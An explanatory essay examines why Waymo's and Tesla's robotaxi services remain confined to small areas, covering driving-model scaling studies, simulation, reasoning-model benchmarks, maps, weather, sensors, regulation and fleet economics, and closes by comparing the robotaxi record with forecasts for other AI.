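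Since July 2026, California has required operators to let emergency crews reach a person by phone within 30 seconds. That should help a fire crew dealing with one stalled car, but not the hundreds of other cars waiting for a response from remote staff. Koopman also wants companies to plan for hurricanes and earthquakes. An earthquake could block streets and cut power and mobile networks, leaving many cars in need of help but unable to contact remote staff.

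## Can more data, simulation and larger models close the gap?

Remote staff can support a large fleet only if its cars rarely need help, so further growth depends on better software. Developers are trying to improve the software with more data and computing power, simulation, and large models that reason in language. All of these have raised test scores, but there is much weaker evidence that they eliminate rare failures.

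### What ten times the computing buys

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo (2025) measured how much their models gain from scale. They trained 84 models, the largest with 118 million parameters, using 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers, or about 5.6 million miles. The models predicted where a car and the road users around it would go over the next 11 seconds. They received a list of objects, a map and the state of the traffic lights instead of camera images, so the results cover prediction and planning but not perception.

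Prediction error fell steadily as computing grew. For a computing budget C, the best model size N and the best number of training examples D followed

N ∝ C^0.63

D ∝ C^0.44

A developer with ten times as much computing should therefore use a model about 4.3 times as large (10^0.63) and about 2.8 times as much data (10^0.44). Baniodeh and colleagues say model size should grow 1.5 times as fast as data, by which they mean the ratio of the exponents. Driving models also need a lot of data for their size. The best language model for the same amount of computing would have about 50 times as many parameters.

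Waymo's fleet covers 2.8 times as much driving in about a month. But the study used only human driving, and a driverless fleet mostly records its own software driving. The fleet also records the people driving around it. Baniodeh and colleagues estimate that a model learns as much from ten miles of observing other road users as from two or three miles of human demonstration, so Waymo is not short of ordinary driving data.

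The team also tested the models' driving in 30-second simulated scenarios. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or travelled much further or much less far than the human driver had. Failures fell as the amount of computing increased. This is encouraging because several earlier studies had found that better prediction did not reliably produce better driving. However, the failure count includes runs without a collision, so it is not a crash rate.

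How far does this go towards another nine of reliability? That depends on how steeply failures fall. The exponents in this table are illustrations, not measurements:

| If failures fall in proportion to | Failures removed by ten times the computing | Computing needed for one nine | Data needed for one nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| C^−0.5 | 68% | 100 times | 8 times |
| C^−0.2 | 37% | 100,000 times | 160 times |
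| C^−0.1 | 21% | 10 billion times | 25,000 times |

A company could manage the top row within a few years but has no realistic chance of managing the bottom row. Baniodeh and colleagues caution that their experiments covered too narrow a range of computing power to establish that failures follow a power law.

A power law that levels off at a constant above zero also fitted their prediction error much better than one that keeps falling towards zero. Some of the remaining error may be unavoidable, since nobody can fully predict what a pedestrian will do, but the team suspects that it comes from the limited dataset, overlapping training examples or the sparse description of each scene. If the scene description is the cause, developers can reduce the error by improving it, but they cannot remove error that comes from pedestrians' unpredictability.

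Researchers at Nvidia found a similar floor with camera images. Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a simple end-to-end model on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving. They measured how far its planned position three seconds ahead was from where the human driver actually went. With the largest error set to 1 and h standing for hours of data, the fit was

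error ≈ 0.543 + 1.358 × h^−0.396

At 8,192 hours of data, this gives 0.581. Unlimited data would lower it to 0.543, an improvement of less than 7%. Naumann and colleagues estimate that a 5% improvement would take another 273,000 hours.

When the team roughly doubled the size of the network's image-processing component, the model needed only about 3,000 hours of data to match the smaller model's best result. Much of the apparent floor therefore came from the smaller model's limits rather than the difficulty of driving, which is a good reason to enlarge models and datasets together.

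The simulator results were worse. On two highway routes with hardly any traffic, the distance the car drove before leaving the road stopped improving after 256 hours of training data, at about one kilometre, even though prediction error kept falling. Naumann and colleagues attribute this partly to the lack of recoveries in recordings of good drivers. Their model was deliberately basic and had no memory of previous images, so the one-kilometre figure doesn't indicate what a commercial system can do. But the result does show that a developer can keep reducing prediction error without improving how the car drives.

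### Lower average error and rare failures

Average driving may improve without any improvement in rare situations. In the Nvidia data, 91.8% of the driving was lane keeping, 5.2% was turning and 3% was changing lanes, so the overall figure mostly reflected lane keeping. Lane keeping improved the most with extra data, while the gains in turning began to level off.

The problem is much bigger for situations as rare as those in WOD-E2E, which make up less than 0.03% of driving. If a model's errors are ten times as large there as elsewhere, they raise its average error by less than 0.3%, which could easily be smaller than the differences between training runs.

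*WOD-E2E* compares 19 entries to Waymo's public challenge and finds that average error was only mildly related to the scores human raters gave. WayNet had one of the lowest average errors but was rated much worse than most other entries, while HMVLM was rated near the top despite a higher average error than many.

In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a simple imitation model on growing numbers of nine-second scenes. Its driving in simulation levelled off after about 20,000 scenes, which is only about 50 hours of driving. Waymo, which saw steady gains, used roughly 9,000 times as much data and enlarged its models as the data grew, so the early plateau is better evidence about small models than about the limits of data.

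The results just before collisions are more worrying. The team used "linear probes", simple classifiers trained to predict a fact, such as where a nearby vehicle will be in a second, from a network's internal activity. If a probe succeeds, the network contains that information in a usable form. With more data, the imitation model got better at ignoring distant, irrelevant vehicles. But before a crash, the signal for the vehicle it was about to hit became strong only in the last second, too late to avoid the collision.

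Choosing training data carefully can help more than adding more of it. Baniodeh and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues that found significant gains from raising the share of long-tail scenes. Raising that share partly addresses the curse of rarity.

Developers can also try to learn more from each recording. A planned path consists of a few numbers, which is very little feedback for a model with billions of parameters. *DriveVLA-W0* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2025) therefore trained a model to predict future camera images as well as the path. On 70 million frames of driving, the extra task gave an advantage that more path data alone did not match. However, the large-scale test had only 100 challenging scenarios, so by the rule of three, even a model that passed them all could still fail 3% of the time.

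### Simulating what rarely happens

Simulation lets a car meet dangerous situations without endangering anyone, but ordinary simulated traffic is as uneventful as the real thing. If a dangerous event has probability p per run, estimating p to within a relative error ε takes roughly

N ≈ 1 ÷ (p × ε²)

runs. For an event that happens once in 100,000 runs, a 10% error requires ten million of them.

Rare-event simulation makes the dangerous cases more common, then corrects for having done so. Let p₀(X) be the probability of a scenario X in normal traffic and q(X) its probability in the altered simulator. Each dangerous run then counts not as 1 but as a weight:

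estimated p = (1/N) × [sum of p₀(Xᵢ) ÷ q(Xᵢ) over the dangerous runs]

Suppose another car cuts in sharply in one of every 10,000 normal runs, and the simulator raises this to one in ten. To correct for this, each run with a sharp cut-in gets a weight of 1/1,000. If 10,000 runs produce 50 crashes, all after such a cut-in, the estimated crash probability is 50 × 0.001 ÷ 10,000, or five in a million per run. Ordinary sampling would probably have produced no crashes in 10,000 runs.

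Engineers don't know in advance which changes make traffic dangerous, so O'Kelly and colleagues used a program to search for them. It ran a batch of scenarios, picked out the most dangerous 1%, made similar scenarios more likely in the next batch and repeated the process. On a simulated stretch of Interstate 80 in California, the program ended up boxing in the test car and making the cars behind it about 20% faster. In one set of tests, ordinary sampling would have needed up to 16 times as many runs for an equally precise estimate.

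The estimate is only as accurate as the model of normal traffic. If the model assumes sharp cut-ins happen once in 10,000 runs but they happen once in 2,000, the true crash risk in the example is five times the estimate. The search can still find useful dangerous scenes when the probabilities are wrong, but engineers would misjudge which ones to fix first.

The measure of danger can also skew the results of a search. O'Kelly and colleagues used the time left before a collision, measured from the centre of the test car. A vehicle alongside can get closer to that centre than one in front or behind, so the search produced a great many sideswipes. A car trained on those scenes would learn mainly to avoid sideswipes. The scenarios also varied only the positions, angles, speeds and driving styles of five other cars.

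Learned simulators could supply some of what programmers leave out. Some learn how road users move. In Waymo's scaling study, part of the simulated traffic imitated real drivers and could react to the car. Others generate camera images. GAIA-1, a 2023 model from Wayve, learned from 4,700 hours of driving to produce video of what might happen next. A developer could use a model like this to generate the same junction in snow, or with a sofa in the road.

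A simulator trained on driving footage has the least material to learn from for rare hazards such as floods and landslides. It might generate a convincing picture of a flooded road but make the water's depth inconsistent from one moment to the next, and a car trained on that scene would learn the wrong behaviour. Such errors are also hard to catch, because engineers have few real landslides to compare with a generated one, whereas they can check a generated lane change against thousands of real examples. Cost is another limit, and Waymo's WOD-E2E paper gives it as the reason for not using a simulator.

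Still, practice in simulation, unlike copying, exposes the software to the results of its own mistakes. Jeon and colleagues also trained a model by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and receives rewards. After training on at most 10,000 scenes, it covered 99% of the distance to its goal and collided far less often than the imitation model. Those scenes contained no traffic lights, and the model received positions instead of images. In its few crashes, it too registered the other vehicle late.

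### Models that reason in language

Large models trained on text and pictures from the internet might supply some of the common sense that human drivers use to handle unfamiliar situations. A model that has learned what floods, parades and fallen power lines look like, and what people do about them, may not need driving recordings of each one.

Developers put this to use in vision-language-action models, which take in camera images, may write out some reasoning, and produce a path. Three recent collections of difficult scenes test them:

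| Test | Scenes | Scale | Best published score found |
|---|---|---|---|
| WOD-E2E | 4,021 clips from Waymo | 4 to 10 | 8.135 |
| KITScenes LongTail | 1,000 scenarios, including closures, accidents and bad weather | 0 to 10 | 5.06 |
| nuReasoning | 20,000 clips from Motional | 0 to 100 | 73.09 |

The scales differ, so nobody should compare scores between rows.

#### WOD-E2E

Waymo's raters scored three possible five-second paths for each scene. Each path started with ten points and lost two for a major fault, such as an unsafe or illegal move, and one for a minor fault, such as needless braking. A model that closely follows a rated path gets that path's score. It loses points as it strays, down to a minimum of four. *GGDriver* (2026) also gives a range of four to ten.

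The best score in the original paper was 7.986. *DriveMA* (2026) reached 8.079, and in October 2026 *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* reported 8.135. Progress has therefore been slow, though a perfect ten is impossible because even the best path in some scenes scored as low as six.

The average can hide serious failures. A model that scored nine on 83% of scenes and drove into the cones on the other 17% would average about 8.15, almost the same as one that scored eight every time. Developers also train the leading models to score well on the test. *DriveMA* used the scoring rule itself as the reward during reinforcement learning, on 479 scenes with published ratings. This is legitimate because the model was still tested on hidden scenes, but part of the gain may come from matching the raters' preferences.

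#### KITScenes LongTail

*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models' driving plans match their written reasoning. In one example, a model wrote that the right side of its lane was closed and that it would slow down and steer left, but it then planned to go straight on at the same speed.

The stated and planned actions disagreed in 50% to 97% of scenarios, depending on the model. This count is strict, because one mismatch among several steering and speed decisions made the whole scenario a disagreement. The stated and planned actions matched in 50% to 77% of individual decisions, which is still poor.

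Eight of the ten reasoning models had higher average scores when the researchers used a simple program to turn each model's stated actions into a path, instead of using the model's own path. The exceptions were Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2, the two best planners in the test, whose own paths scored higher. Alpamayo 2 had the top score of 5.06. On this scale, a safe path that ignores the route instruction gets up to four points, and the right manoeuvre at the wrong speed gets up to seven.

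Most of the driving models that reason scored higher than those that don't, although AutoVLA scored below two of the ordinary models. But when Wagner and colleagues hid Alpamayo 2's written reasoning from the part that plans the path, the model's score changed only from 5.06 to 5.10. Turning the reasoning into nonsense had only a moderate effect. The benefit may come from what these models learned in training rather than from the reasoning they write while driving.

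#### nuReasoning

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence for that explanation in *nuReasoning*. They trained versions of the same model on the same scenes, with and without human-checked explanations of where things were, what the driver decided and what would have happened otherwise. Training on the explanations raised the planning score from 64.98 to 73.09, even though the model wrote no reasoning while driving.

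A separate version that did write out its reasoning scored slightly lower than an equivalent version that didn't (70.23 against 70.91) and took 1.7 seconds per plan instead of 0.2. At 40 mph, a car travels about 100 feet in 1.7 seconds. Faster chips would shorten the delay, but writing out the reasoning has so far brought no benefit.

#### What the tests leave out

All three tests are "open-loop": the model proposes a path but doesn't drive it. Other road users don't react to the proposal, and small mistakes cannot grow into large ones. A path that edges towards a closed lane may get a decent score over five seconds, even if the car would be among the road workers after ten. Simulated tests such as Bench2Drive, which has 220 short routes, let mistakes accumulate, but in artificial surroundings.

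The tests also leave out any hazard that the search for scenes missed, and they contain few scenes compared with the number a fleet encounters. WOD-E2E has 1,505 test clips. Even if a model handled every one correctly, its true failure rate could still be as high as one in 500 by the rule of three. Such scenes turn up about once in 3,000 miles, so a car could fail as often as once every 1.5 million miles, or about 33 times in the 50 million miles that Waymo drives in a quarter.

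These scores are for research models, most of which use only cameras, not for the software in Waymo's or Tesla's robotaxis. The commercial systems may be considerably better, but outsiders have no comparable scores for them.

### Why one bad habit can survive retraining

Programmers can rewrite a faulty rule in conventional software, but an end-to-end model has no separate rule for stopped school buses. The parameters that determine how it responds to them also affect how it responds to delivery vans, red lights and everything else, so engineers have to change its behavior indirectly, by training it on more examples.

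Those examples are easily lost in the rest of the data. Waymo's scaling study used 541 million training examples, about nine for each 30-second recording. If engineers added 1,000 recordings of school buses, those recordings would supply about one in every 60,000 examples. With Waymo's batch size of 512, one of these examples would appear roughly every 117 batches.

Engineers can show the model the bus recordings more often, and targeted data seems to help. When Huang and colleagues limited roadworks to 20% of their training clips, the planning score fell from 73.09 to 68.12, although the limit also reduced the total amount of data. But with heavy repetition, the model may memorise the particular streets in the recordings or start stopping for every parked bus.

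A model may also learn the wrong cue. Jeon and colleagues removed the surrounding vehicles from their simulated scenes, which should have made driving easier, but the models left the road more often. They had apparently relied on other cars to tell where the road went. A model could similarly learn to stop for a school bus because the cars around it have stopped, and then drive past one when no other cars are around. In the study, more data reduced the models' dependence on other vehicles but did not eliminate it.

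Even a successful correction may not change how the car steers. Jeon and colleagues altered their models' internal predictions about another vehicle and found that the planned path changed in 113 of 181 cases. In the other 38%, the plan stayed the same, sometimes because it was already reasonable. Wagner's results suggest the same weakness, since a model can learn to write "stop for the bus" and still plan to drive on.

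Retraining can also make something else worse. In the nuReasoning experiments, adding explanations of drivers' decisions to a model that already had spatial explanations raised its overall score by a point, but its paths became slightly less like those of human drivers. None of these experiments tried to remove a single behavior from a working robotaxi, so they don't show how often such repairs fail, but they do suggest why engineers need to retest everything after each repair.

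Testing the repair takes many encounters as well. To show that a car now fails at fewer than one stopped bus in 1,000, engineers need about 3,000 encounters without a failure. They can reach that number quickly by replaying recordings, but the replays cover only the kinds of encounter already recorded. It would be easier to verify a separate safety check that prevents the car from moving while a bus has its stop arm out. The check would still depend on the car detecting the arm, and engineers would have to decide what the car should do when a police officer waves it through.

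## Why do services stay inside small areas?

Small areas keep testing manageable, because engineers need to check each fix only on the streets and in the weather where the cars will drive. A small fleet would also be slow and expensive to run over a large territory. In most places where Waymo carries passengers, the law allows it to drive well beyond its service area, so legal limits alone don't explain why the areas are small.

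A company that limits its service to fewer kinds of road and weather has fewer hazards to find and fix. Kellari (2024), in *Three reasons why you shouldn’t sell your car just yet*, gives the example of a hazard that occurs once every 10,000 miles. One car driving eight hours a day at 30 mph would need about 42 days to encounter it, and perhaps another 42 to test the fix. Waymo's fleet now covers 10,000 miles in under half an hour, so hazards that common no longer hold it back, but much rarer ones still do.

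### How Waymo opens a city

Waymo starts in a new city by having people drive its cars down every street to collect data for a detailed map. The software then drives with a safety driver at the wheel. According to Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025), the company compares the software's performance with an established baseline, looks for anything peculiar to the city and refines the software where necessary. It then removes the safety driver and carries only employees, followed by people invited from a waiting list. Eventually anyone with the app can order a ride.

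Waymo also tests its cars on private tracks, which prepares the software for dangerous conditions in any city. Engineers there can make a car skid on ice without endangering anyone.

| Stage | Dallas | Denver | San Diego |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement or first tests | July 2025 | September 2025 | Early 2025 |
| Driverless, without public riders | Late 2025 | July 2026 | July 2026 |
| First public riders | February 2026 | September 1, 2026 | September 1, 2026 |
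| Open to everyone | August 4, 2026 | Not by the end of October | October 14, 2026 |

The first public riders came about seven months after work started in Dallas, a year in Denver and up to 20 months in San Diego. The San Diego figure may overstate the work involved, because SanDiegoVille (2025) describes the early tests only as initial and human-supervised.

Most of the time is spent preparing to remove the specialist. *No-mo drivers* (Metzger, 2026) reports that this stage took ten months in Denver, and the first public riders followed within two months.

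Waymo can prepare many cities at once, so long preparation doesn't have to mean few launches. It took its first riders in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando on a single day, according to its *Ready to Ride* (2026). It did the same in Denver, San Diego and Tampa that September, according to *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026).

Waymo says that local peculiarities are "becoming fewer with every city". If that continues, new cities would eventually stop presenting surprises. But most of Waymo's cities so far are in the warm southern half of the country, and experience in Dallas probably helps a lot in Houston but less in Boston.

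New service areas start small by design. Chris Bonelli, who handles product communications at Waymo, told The Colorado Sun (2026) that the company opens with about 50 square miles, usually downtown and the surrounding neighbourhoods, and expands once it gains confidence. In October 2026, Waymo was carrying invited riders within a 24-square-mile area of Las Vegas.

Freeway rides come even later. When Waymo opened its Dallas service to everyone, it had not yet begun driverless freeway testing there. It called that testing "the final step" before offering freeway rides.

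### What detailed maps do

Waymo's maps record lane lines, speed limits, traffic signals, stop signs and crosswalks, which helps the software predict what other drivers will do. For example, the map can show that a car approaching from a side street has a stop sign. If the car is going too fast to stop, the software can react early.

Maps can also contain local rules. Waymo (2020) cites San Francisco's "Safety Zones", where a car may not pass a stopped bus at more than 10 mph unless otherwise posted. Mapping trips also provide unusual scenes for training. In Los Angeles' Fashion District, for example, hundreds of mannequins stand outside the shops, and software could mistake them for pedestrians waiting to cross.

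By August 2026 Waymo was describing its maps as a "prior", a statistician's word for what one believes before seeing new evidence. Suppose that one in 10,000 lanes that the map shows as open is actually closed. The car's sensors detect 95% of closures and raise a false alarm at one open lane in 1,000. After one alarm, the odds of a real closure are

(1 ÷ 9,999) × (0.95 ÷ 0.001) ≈ 0.095

which is a probability of about 9%. A second, independent alarm would raise it to 99%. The map protects the car from braking at every false alarm, but it can also make the software slow to believe that a road has changed. Waymo has not said that this caused any of its cars to enter closed freeway lanes.

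The cars help keep the map current by comparing it with what their sensors detect and uploading any differences. Waymo shares the changes with the fleet, in some cases after its mapping team has checked them. Waymo does not publish its mapping costs, but they can be roughly estimated. An area of 50 square miles might contain 1,000 miles of street. Driving each mile ten times at 12 mph would take about 830 hours and cost about $42,000 at an assumed $50 an hour. People also have to process and check the map, which could easily cost more than the driving.

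Maps are cheapest to keep current where the cars drive often. Two dozen cars, each driving 150 miles a day, would cover an area with about 1,000 miles of streets three or four times a day on average. Spread over Colorado's nearly 90,000 miles of public road, the same cars would pass each stretch about once every 25 days. Companies that rely on maps therefore have a reason to stay in compact areas with plenty of passengers, even though the first survey is fairly cheap.

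An older Robohub essay suggests a compromise in which cars use an ordinary navigation map in most places and a detailed one only in problem areas. This would cost less, but it works only if a car can tell when it has reached a problem area, and software that is overconfident in unfamiliar situations may fail to do so.

### Snow, floods and freeways

Snow hides lane markings, makes roads slippery and piles up at the roadside in shapes that maps don't show. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes heated, self-cleaning sensors and software that distinguishes snow, slush and ice from bare road and slows the car when it detects less grip.

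At that time, Waymo had driven "tens of thousands of miles" in snowy conditions, compared with more than 100 million driverless miles overall. By the rule of three, even 90,000 miles without an injury would show only that the injury rate was probably below 33 per million miles. That limit is nearly nine times the human rate Waymo uses as a benchmark.

Waymo itself left widespread snow and ice out of the conditions it asked California to approve in 2026, which included rain, fog and hail, according to Electrek's *Waymo wins California approval to expand robotaxis across 18 counties* (2026). Denver will be a better test of how the service handles snow, since this is Waymo's first winter with public riders in a city that regularly gets heavy snow. Waymo has also announced service in Toronto, but not until 2028. It has not given snow as the reason for the wait, and it also has to set up in a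 new country.

Heavy rain can stop a service even where regulators allow driving in rain. On November 18, 2026, Waymo paused service in San Francisco after several of its cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams, Campbell reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). The following Monday, it stopped service across the Bay Area at 4 a.m., before the next storm arrived. Waymo chose to pause both times, though ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reported that city officials had asked everyone to avoid nonessential travel, so many human drivers may have stayed home too.

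California and Waymo both limited freeway driving in November. Without freeways, a large service area is less useful to passengers. A 20-mile trip takes an hour on streets where traffic averages 20 mph, but about half an hour if the car can cover 16 of those miles on a freeway at 55 mph.

### Are cameras enough?

Waymo and Tesla disagree about which sensors a car needs to drive over a wide area without a human. Tesla relies on cameras, and in 2019 Musk called lidar "a fool's errand" and said that "anyone relying on lidar is doomed", according to Carscoops' *Musk Called Lidar A Fool’s Errand*.

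The case for Tesla's camera-based approach is that people drive with their eyes, and that cameras are cheap enough to install in every car Tesla sells. Customers' cars then record far more driving than any robotaxi fleet could. Tesla has 10 billion miles of training data, about 37 times Waymo's total driverless miles through June.

Waymo replied in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), an essay by Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice-president of onboard software. He writes that cameras "aren't enough" and that combining them with lidar and radar gives the car a view no single sensor can match. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, made the argument more carefully that month. He accepted that cameras are reasonable for driver assistance, or for roughly matching human drivers, but said that for a system meant to be much safer than people, weak sensing produces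 "a safety curve that flattens out way too early". In one of his examples, lidar detected a pedestrian in a Phoenix dust storm when the cameras could barely see anything.

Extra sensors help most when they fail at different times. Suppose cameras miss one pedestrian in 1,000 and lidar independently misses one in 1,000. Together they would miss only one in a million, a thousandfold improvement over either sensor alone. But if some condition, such as a parked van blocking the view, defeats both sensors once in 10,000 encounters, the combined system can be at most ten times better than either one.

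The public evidence doesn't show how large the gain is in practice. Thirumalai told Axios that visibility was far better with all three kinds of sensor than with one or more removed, but the essay gives no figures. Waymo also has an interest in the answer, since the standards it recommends would favour a company with its equipment and head start.

Better sensing would have prevented few of the failures that have limited Waymo's service. Lidar may well make the cars safer, but it doesn't determine how they respond to what they detect. The car that drove into deep floodwater in April, for example, had already detected the water.

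Waymo uses a program called the Critic to search millions of miles of driving each week for bad behaviour, so that engineers can concentrate on the hardest cases. It also uses models that interpret images and language to give the driving software hints about unfamiliar scenes, such as a police officer's hand signals. Thirumalai says in the essay that these models are too slow to control the car directly. The hints evidently have limits, because Waymo had to recall its cars over police hand signals less than three months after the essay was published.

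The essay also explains Waymo's "false summit" remark about growing driver assistance into full autonomy. Thirumalai argues that a system matures only when it is solely responsible for driving, because human supervisors may unconsciously handle new situations for the system. When a person takes over, the company does not learn what the software would have done.

This is a good reason to distrust supervised miles as proof of safety, but a weaker reason not to learn from them. When a driver takes over, that marks a moment engineers should examine, and Waymo trained the models in its scaling study on human driving. Tesla's driverless service grew out of driver assistance, which also counts against the strong form of the claim. But nobody outside Tesla can yet measure how safe the service is, and customers' cars still need a driver's attention.

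### Why Tesla has boundaries too

Reliance on lidar and detailed maps does not seem to be the main reason services stay small. Tesla rejected both, yet it began in part of Austin rather than almost everywhere at once, and its driverless service is still confined to bounded areas.

Tesla's customers can use Full Self-Driving under supervision on most American roads, so the software can drive outside the company's robotaxi service areas. Tesla limits the service to places where it is willing to let the software drive unsupervised, which suggests that the company either doubts the software's reliability elsewhere or wants more evidence of it.

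Maps could still be a burden for Waymo despite this comparison. Tesla's service area in Houston is much larger than Waymo's, as expected if a company without detailed maps can expand more easily. But a company can also cover a large area by accepting longer waits, and a larger area doesn't necessarily mean more rides.

The comparison also doesn't show that cameras are the reason for Tesla's caution. Tesla is new to driverless operation, and Waymo also started small in Phoenix, even though it used lidar and maps. Any operator has to charge and clean its cars and retrieve those that get stuck, whatever sensors they use.

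### What the law allows

Colorado has allowed driverless cars throughout the state since a 2017 law, provided they obey state and federal road rules. Waymo still chose to open in only part of Denver. (A State Patrol spokesperson told The Colorado Sun that Waymo has an agreement to operate only within the city, so informal arrangements may matter even where the law is permissive.)

Texas and Arizona have had permissive rules for years, though Texas now requires a state authorisation. Even so, Waymo's service areas in Dallas and Houston were about the same size in September as its area in San Diego, where it needed approval from two state agencies. Its area in Phoenix was only slightly larger than the one in the San Francisco Bay Area.

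In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether and where driverless cars may use public roads. The Public Utilities Commission then decides whether they may carry paying passengers, based largely on the company's plan for passenger safety. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) gives the dates of Waymo's four applications:

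| Territory | Motor Vehicles approval | Filing with the Commission | Commission approval | Days from filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | Before filing | Dec 12, 2022 | Aug 10, 2023 | 241 |
| Parts of Los Angeles, more of the Peninsula | Jan 11, 2024 | Jan 19, 2024 | Mar 1, 2024 | 42 |
| More of the Peninsula, San José | Mar 17, 2025 | Mar 26, 2025 | May 19, 2025 | 54 |
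| Parts of 18 counties, and a new vehicle | Nov 21, 2025 | Jan 28, 2026 | Aug 14, 2026 | 198 |

The latest approval came almost nine months after the first agency's, though Waymo spent 68 days of that time preparing its filing. San Diego's transit agency protested that stalled cars could block its trolleys, that the service would hurt taxi companies and that local governments should have a say. The Commission's staff ruled that these were policy objections outside the scope of the application. California's process can be slow, but it prevents individual cities from vetoing the service.

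The wait for a permit may have delayed the San Diego service, since Waymo opened it to the public 18 days after the August approval. But the Department of Motor Vehicles had already cleared the wider territory for driverless cars in November 2025, and Waymo began staff-only rides in San Diego at about the same time as in Denver and Tampa. Waymo may have seen little reason to hurry before it could charge fares. The permit might account for some months of delay, but it doesn't explain why the San Diego service covers only about 50 square miles.

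The August approval covers far more territory than Waymo can serve. Electrek describes it as covering the whole Bay Area, whose nine counties have nearly 7,000 square miles of land. Waymo was serving about 5% of that in September. Much of the rest is hills and farmland, but the approval also covers Sacramento, where Waymo had not opened by the end of October. eWeek's *Waymo Wins Approval for Wider Robotaxi Service Across California* reports that the company first needs to set up depots, charging facilities and other local infrastructure.

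The law is a much firmer barrier elsewhere. The Robot Report describes a New York City permit that let Waymo test a limited number of cars in parts of Manhattan and downtown Brooklyn, but only with safety drivers. Tesla faces a similar barrier in the Bay Area. In March 2026 a Commission official said that Tesla was "not operating an autonomous vehicle service" there and held the kind of permit limousine companies use.

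### Cars, depots and empty miles

A small fleet gives better service in a small area. Suppose that 12 of Waymo's cars in Denver are free at a given moment, scattered at random over 50 square miles. The average straight-line distance from a passenger to the nearest one is roughly

distance ≈ ½ × √(area ÷ number of free cars)

or about one mile. Allowing for detours and a speed of 15 mph, the passenger waits about five minutes. If the same cars had to cover 500 square miles, the wait would be about 16 minutes. Waymo would need ten times as many cars to bring it back to five.

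Passengers leave when waits get longer, so each car earns less. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars in California each gave about 21 rides a day and drove 8.2 miles per ride, nearly half of them without a passenger. RideWise, a price-comparison tool, put the average Waymo fare that year at $19.69, which The Colorado Sun noted was 13% more than Uber's. At that price, a Waymo car in California would take in about $415 a day, or $2.40 for every mile it drove.

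Waymo does not publish the cost of its cars or depots. The example below assumes a $100,000 car that lasts five years and a depot that costs $2 million a year to run, whether or not it is full:

| Per car per day | 400 cars, 21 rides each | 25 cars, 21 rides each | 25 cars, 7 rides each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fares | $415 | $415 | $138 |
| Car | $55 | $55 | $55 |
| Depot | $14 | $219 | $219 |
| Left for all other costs | $346 | $141 | −$136 |

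The other costs include electricity, cleaning, insurance, maps and remote staff. A small fleet in a busy area might eventually cover its costs, but the same fleet spread over quiet suburbs would lose money even before these other costs were counted.

Lowering the price of a car helps less than giving it more rides. In November 2026, Tesla opened orders for its Cybercab to selected customers at $29,990, InsideEVs reported. If the car in the example had that price and drove as far as Waymo's cars in California do, it would cost about 10 cents a mile over its life instead of 32, saving $38 a day. Increasing its rides from 7 to 21 a day would bring in another $277.

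Hoodline (2026) reports that Waymo is also trying to reduce the cost of each vehicle by using a simpler set of sensors in its new van, the Ojai. The Chinese manufacturer Zeekr builds the vans, and Waymo fits them out in Arizona.

In August 2026, Electrek reported that Waymo had almost 1,000 new Ojai robotaxis sitting in Arizona, equal to about a quarter of its fleet, so the supply of cars did not seem to be the tightest limit. Some may have been waiting for equipment, but cars also need depots, chargers and a city that is ready for them.

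The supply of cars would matter much more in a national service. Waymo had about 2.4 cars per square mile of service area in September. Covering all the urban land in the United States at that density would take about 250,000 cars. According to Electrek, Waymo says it is working towards a factory capacity of tens of thousands of cars a year. At 20,000 a year, building that fleet would take more than 12 years, even if no cars wore out. Waymo is also testing a Hyundai model, which would give it a second supplier.

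### If the law were the only obstacle

If nothing but the law held robotaxis back, they would already operate everywhere the law allows.

| Current limit | Who set it | Does the law allow more? |
|---|---|---|
| Edge of the Denver service area | Waymo | Yes, throughout Colorado |
| Edges of the Dallas and Houston areas | Waymo and Tesla | Yes |
| Edge of the Bay Area service area | Waymo | Yes |
| No Bay Area service during November's storms | Waymo | Yes |
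| No freeways outside California | Waymo | Yes |
| No freeways in California | The state | No |
| A person at the wheel of Tesla's Bay Area cars | The state | No |
| No driverless service in New York City | The state and city | No |

The first five limits would therefore vanish, leaving the last three. Repealing the rules behind those three could open New York, a huge taxi market, though Waymo would still have to prepare for winters there. Tesla could take the drivers out of its Bay Area cars if it trusted the software there. Waymo might well stay off California's freeways, since it has stopped using freeways in states that never ordered it to.

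Technical limits are hard to separate from financial ones. Waymo loses fares when it pauses service during a storm or stops using freeways, even though its cars and depots are already in place, so money alone can't explain those decisions. The boundary of its Denver service area could be due to either technical or financial limits. According to The Colorado Sun, Waymo may expand the area depending on customer demand and its ability to meet its safety goals.

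## Does the robotaxi record show that other AI will also arrive late?

People who forecast AI often cite robotaxis as a warning that an impressive demonstration is weak evidence that a dependable product is close. Google's cars could give a flawless ride around Palo Alto in about 2014, yet Waymo still serves only bounded areas. The warning is sound for tasks in which, as in driving, mistakes do harm before anyone can correct them. For mathematics and much of software, it would have led to forecasts that were far too slow.

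### Karpathy's decade

In his October 2025 interview with Patel, Andrej Karpathy argued in detail that the lesson applies to other AI. Some people had called 2025 the year of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer much as an employee would. Karpathy preferred "the decade of agents". He used coding agents every day but would not yet have hired one as an intern, because agents did not retain what people told them, used computers poorly and were not intelligent enough. His ten-year estimate was an intuition. After about 15 years of watching AI predictions, he judged the remaining problems solvable but difficult.

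Much of that intuition came from his five years of self-driving work at Tesla. Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself in 1986, so by his count the gap between demonstration and product was already almost 40 years. He didn't accept that self-driving had taken a decade, because he won't consider it finished until people no longer need driving licences.

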